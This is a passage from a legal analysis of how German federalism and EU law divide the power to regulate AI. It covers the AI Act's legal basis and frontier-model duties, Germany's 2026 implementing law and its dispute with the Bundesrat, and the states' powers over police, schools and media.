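In March 2021 the court held the whole statute void. The federal Civil Code already limited rents for privately financed flats, and the court found those limits exhaustive. When the federation has regulated a concurrent subject exhaustively, the states lose their power over it, even if a state law pursues the same aim. A landlord could have obeyed both laws by charging the lower rent, which in Canada would usually have been enough to save the stricter law.

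A complete federal statute on frontier AI would therefore prevent Bavaria from adding a stricter test or banning a model that the national regulator had cleared. The Bundestag could expressly allow state rules in the statute. Until the Bundestag legislated, Bavaria could pass its own frontier AI law, as California did, unless EU law prevented it.

### The AI Act and the internal market

The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it. Since 1992 the Basic Law has required the Bundesrat's consent before Germany transfers more powers, which gives the state governments a say in what they lose. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that its internal market works, though some of the Act's limits on biometric tools rest on a separate power over data protection. A qualified majority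 of governments can pass such a law, so the others can outvote Germany.

Germany won the case that limits the EU's internal market power. In 1998 an EU directive banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship, and the German government sued. In the first Tobacco Advertising case, in 2000, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive, holding that the internal market power is not a general power to regulate the market. A measure must genuinely help to remove obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. It is not enough that national laws differ and might one day cause a problem.

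The court accepted that the EU could ban tobacco advertising in newspapers, because newspapers cross borders and differing national rules could obstruct their trade. But banning it on posters, or on parasols and ashtrays used in hotels, did nothing to help trade in those products. The directive also did not guarantee that products complying with it could circulate freely. The court added that protecting health may be a decisive reason for a market measure, as long as the measure really serves the market. The EU then passed a narrower ban covering the press, radio, the internet and sponsorship with cross-border effects. Germany sued again and lost in 2006.

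The AI Act has a stronger legal basis than the 1998 directive. Software crosses borders more easily than newspapers, some member states were planning AI laws of their own, and the Act limits their power to restrict AI systems that comply with it. The legal basis would be weakest for a model that its developer never offers to anyone, because there would be no trade to protect. The same problem arises under Canada's trade and commerce power. The Act largely avoids this problem by applying to models that a company places on the EU market.

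The two-month period for a direct challenge by a member state ended in 2024. A developer that the Commission fines could still argue in court that the rule it broke goes beyond the EU's powers.

### Duties for the most capable models

All developers of general-purpose models have basic duties under the AI Act, such as publishing a summary of their training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, but the Commission can also designate a model based on its abilities or number of users. The Commission can adjust the threshold by a delegated act, without a new statute.

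A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

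Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these duties, which it exercises through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

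The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal published it on July 24, according to a law firm's note, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It took effect three days later. The most significant change, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postpones duties for many high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit checks. These duties now begin in December 2027. The amendment also prohibits AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. These prohibitions were due to take effect on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

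The amendment left the duties on frontier models in place. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the amendment expanded the enforcement powers of the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office now also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so the Commission is mainly responsible for overseeing a frontier developer's chatbot.

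### What the AI Act leaves to Germany

The AI Act covers most of the sample law for any model that a company offers in the EU.

| Sample-law duty | AI Act | What Germany might add |
|---|---|---|
| Register with a regulator | Notify the Commission of each model with systemic risk | A register of developers that keep their models to themselves |
| Publish a safety plan and test before release | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks; no general duty to publish the full plan | Very little |
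| Report serious incidents | Report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities | Reports needed for national security |
| Obey orders to halt training or withdraw a model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model; no express power to stop a training run | Possibly a power to halt training |
| Face penalties | Fines from the Commission; no criminal penalties | Ordinary criminal law |

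Germany could not easily make the EU's duties stricter. Once the EU has harmonised a subject under Article 114, a member state may introduce a stricter rule only if it has new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and the problem is specific to that state. Germany would struggle to meet the second condition, because the danger of an AI catastrophe is not specific to Germany.

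The main part of the sample law that Germany could still enact is the power to halt training. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and it leaves national security to the member states. A developer would cite the Act's first recital, according to which member states may not restrict the development of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the rules that follow.

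Germany could more easily defend an order to halt a model's training if the company was keeping the model for its own use, or if the model threatened national security, than if the company was about to sell it across the EU. In the last case, Germany would be making a decision that the Act reserves for the Commission. The power would also have limited practical effect, since most frontier developers train their models outside Germany.

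Germany can keep punishing people under its general criminal law for acts such as sabotaging computers or causing death by negligence. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so companies face administrative fines. It is doubtful whether Germany could make it a crime to breach the AI Act's duties for frontier models, because only the Commission enforces those duties.

### Who executes federal law

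Under Article 83 of the Basic Law, the states carry out federal laws in their own right unless the Basic Law provides otherwise. They normally choose and fund the authorities that do this, and under Article 84 the federal government may check only whether the states follow the law. The same division applies when German authorities enforce an EU regulation.

On a few subjects, including nuclear power, the states act on the federation's behalf under Article 85 and must follow its instructions. In 1990 the Constitutional Court upheld a federal instruction to North Rhine-Westphalia about licensing a reactor at Kalkar, over the state government's objections.

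Articles 86 and 87 cover laws that the federation executes itself. The most useful provision for AI is Article 87(3), which lets the Bundestag set up a national authority, or give new tasks to an existing one, in any area where the federation can legislate. The Bundestag needs the Bundesrat's consent only if the authority needs regional or local offices. A national regulator for a handful of frontier developers would not need them, so the Bundestag could, without the states' agreement, give such a regulator the power to halt training.

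A joint federal and state regulator would be possible in Canada but is much harder to set up in Germany. In 2007 the Constitutional Court ruled against job centres that federal and local authorities ran together, because citizens must be able to tell which level of government is responsible for a decision. The two levels could not avoid this rule by agreeing to work together. In 2010 Germany amended the Basic Law to keep the job centres.

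The Bundesrat can veto some federal laws, including those that set binding administrative procedures for the states. On other laws, it can request a mediation committee with the Bundestag and then object. If a simple majority of the Bundesrat objects, a majority of all Bundestag members can override the objection.

### The first draft of the implementing law

National authorities enforce the AI Act's rules on most AI systems, such as hiring software and AI in medical devices. Each member state had to name its authorities by August 2, 2025, but Germany missed the deadline. Its governing coalition had collapsed in November 2024, and a new government took office only in May 2025.

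In September 2025 the federal digital ministry (BMDS) published a draft law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025), that would make the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) the main supervisor of AI. The agency already regulated electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways. An independent chamber inside it would supervise sensitive uses such as law enforcement and migration, including uses by state authorities.

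The states' data protection authorities objected before the ministry had finished the draft. In the press release *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025), Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, warned that the draft would massively weaken fundamental rights. The authorities argued that the AI Act had already given them the job of supervising these sensitive uses. But the Act also lets a member state choose another authority that meets the same standards of independence, so they overstated their case.

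The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of the federal and state data protection authorities, argued that the Basic Law does not let a federal agency supervise how state authorities use high-risk AI. It also expected more bureaucracy, since data protection authorities would remain responsible for the same systems under other EU rules.

The state governments disagreed about the draft. Hamburg told the ministry that market surveillance, meaning checks on products already on sale, is in principle a matter for the states. It also complained that the draft did not distinguish between AI in government and AI in business. Hesse fully accepted the draft's reasons for rejecting other models of supervision.

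### The dispute with the Bundesrat

The bill the Bundestag debated on March 20, 2026 no longer gave the agency this power over state bodies. Each state would instead name its own authority to supervise its ministries, police, schools and municipalities. The constitutional objection probably contributed to the change.

According to the bill's explanatory notes, the federation based the law mainly on its power over economic affairs, and the fines on its power over criminal law. The government argued that a federal law was necessary under Article 72(2) so that supervisors across Germany would apply the same standards. It had considered a single authority for all AI systems, if necessary under a treaty with the states, but rejected this mainly because there was too little time before the EU's deadline. That deadline had passed seven months earlier, though a treaty would have delayed the law further.

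One week after the debate, the Bundesrat asked the federation to centralise supervision after all. According to the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026), the Bundesrat feared that many state authorities would interpret the AI Act differently and compete for the same few experts. It gave the example of tax software, which one state develops and all the others use. Up to 16 authorities might have to assess the same program and could reach different conclusions. The Bundesrat proposed that the developing state's authority decide for all of them, but the final law does not include this rule.

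The government estimated that market surveillance would cost the states about €26 million a year, compared with €5.8 million for the Federal Network Agency. The Bundesrat considered the estimates unreliable and wanted the federation to pay. Under Article 104a of the Basic Law, each level normally pays for its own tasks.

The government refused to give the agency responsibility for AI in products such as machines, toys and medical devices. It argued that an inspector cannot judge the risk of an AI system separately from the product containing it, and that companies wanted to keep dealing with the authorities they knew. This argument is convincing for a surgical robot but has little bearing on who should check a state's tax software. The government promised only to consider the Bundesrat's proposals on that question.

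In June, the Bundestag's digital committee amended the bill to provide for a federal and state committee on AI and to require the government to review the new structure within 18 months, according to its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The governing parties voted for the bill. The Greens opposed it because they thought supervision would be too weak, and the far-right AfD opposed it because it thought the bill would create too much bureaucracy. The Left abstained because it doubted that a chamber made up of the agency's president and vice-presidents could be independent enough. The Bundestag passed the bill on June 11.

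The Bundesrat's digital committee was still dissatisfied, and in the *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026) it recommended mediation to fundamentally revise the law. It named two constitutional ways to centralise supervision: a treaty between the federation and the states, or wider use of Article 87(3). The second would work well for products that companies sell across Germany, but is more doubtful for software that a state uses in its own offices, because the federation would be supervising another level of government.

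On July 10 the full chamber decided not to ask for mediation. The Bundesrat (2026) recorded the decision without giving reasons. Mediation would probably have delayed the law beyond August 2, when more of the AI Act's rules took effect, and the Bundesrat could not have vetoed the law anyway.

### What the implementing law does

The law entered into force on July 29, 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the official text, makes the Federal Network Agency responsible for every AI system that the law does not assign to another authority. Existing product safety authorities, many of them run by the states, supervise AI in the products they already check. The federal financial regulator supervises AI that banks and insurers use directly in their financial business. It therefore checks a bank's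 credit-scoring software, while the Federal Network Agency checks the bank's hiring software.

The agency also runs a centre that advises other authorities and encourages them to interpret the AI Act in the same way, but its recommendations do not bind the states. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) has said that states may delegate their supervision of AI systems to it, as some have done in energy law, where they have paid the agency to regulate small networks for them. A state that delegates AI supervision does not have to hire its own experts.

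The law covers AI systems and creates no new duties for businesses, because their duties come directly from the AI Act. It has almost no effect on developers of frontier models. The long dispute in Germany was mainly about who would check the use of AI in areas such as hiring, policing and tax collection, not about the dangers that the sample law addresses.

### Police, schools and media

The states have the most freedom over how their own institutions use AI. They write the laws for all police forces except federal ones, such as the border police. Hesse, for example, let its police use software from the American company Palantir to search and combine large collections of data. Hamburg passed a law allowing similar analysis but had not yet used it.

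In February 2023 the Constitutional Court found both laws unconstitutional. The states had the power to legislate, but their laws violated people's right to control their personal data. The laws let the police analyse almost unlimited amounts of data, including data about people who had done nothing wrong, without requiring a sufficiently concrete danger. The court also pointed to the particular risks of self-learning systems, whose reasoning may be hard to trace. States can still permit police data analysis if the law strictly limits the data and methods, or if the police use it only against a specific danger to especially important interests. The court voided Hamburg's provision immediately and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

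The AI Act leaves the German states another decision about policing. It generally prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, but lets member states permit it for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. In Germany, each state decides by law whether its police may use it to prevent such dangers. In December 2024, Hesse passed a law allowing this.

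The states are also responsible for schools. Each state decides whether pupils may use chatbots in class or in exams, and its own authority supervises AI in state schools. The AI Act's duties for software that grades pupils or decides on admissions apply in every state. The federation cannot write a national curriculum on AI, but since a constitutional amendment in 2019 it can help pay for digital equipment in schools.

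The states' power over the media goes back to a dispute in 1960, when Chancellor Konrad Adenauer tried to set up a national television channel. In 1961 the Constitutional Court stopped him, holding that the federation controlled the technical transmission of broadcasts but not the programmes. All 16 states now regulate broadcasters and online media through a joint treaty. Because the states hold this power, the implementing law leaves it to state authorities to supervise AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising.

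### The conference of digital ministers

The federal and state digital ministers have met regularly since 2024 in a conference meant to reduce differences between their policies, including on AI. Whittington and colleagues found that the conference cannot make binding decisions. The ministers choose the agenda and have to carry out any agreement themselves, so a state can vote for a common approach to testing AI and then fail to introduce it. It is too early to tell how often this will happen.

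Germany's federal and state governments could make joint decisions on AI binding, as they have for government computer systems. Under a treaty based on Article 91c of the Basic Law, an IT Planning Council can set common technical and security standards if the federation and at least 11 states agree. Those standards bind all 16 states, but they cover how public authorities exchange data, not whether an AI system is safe.
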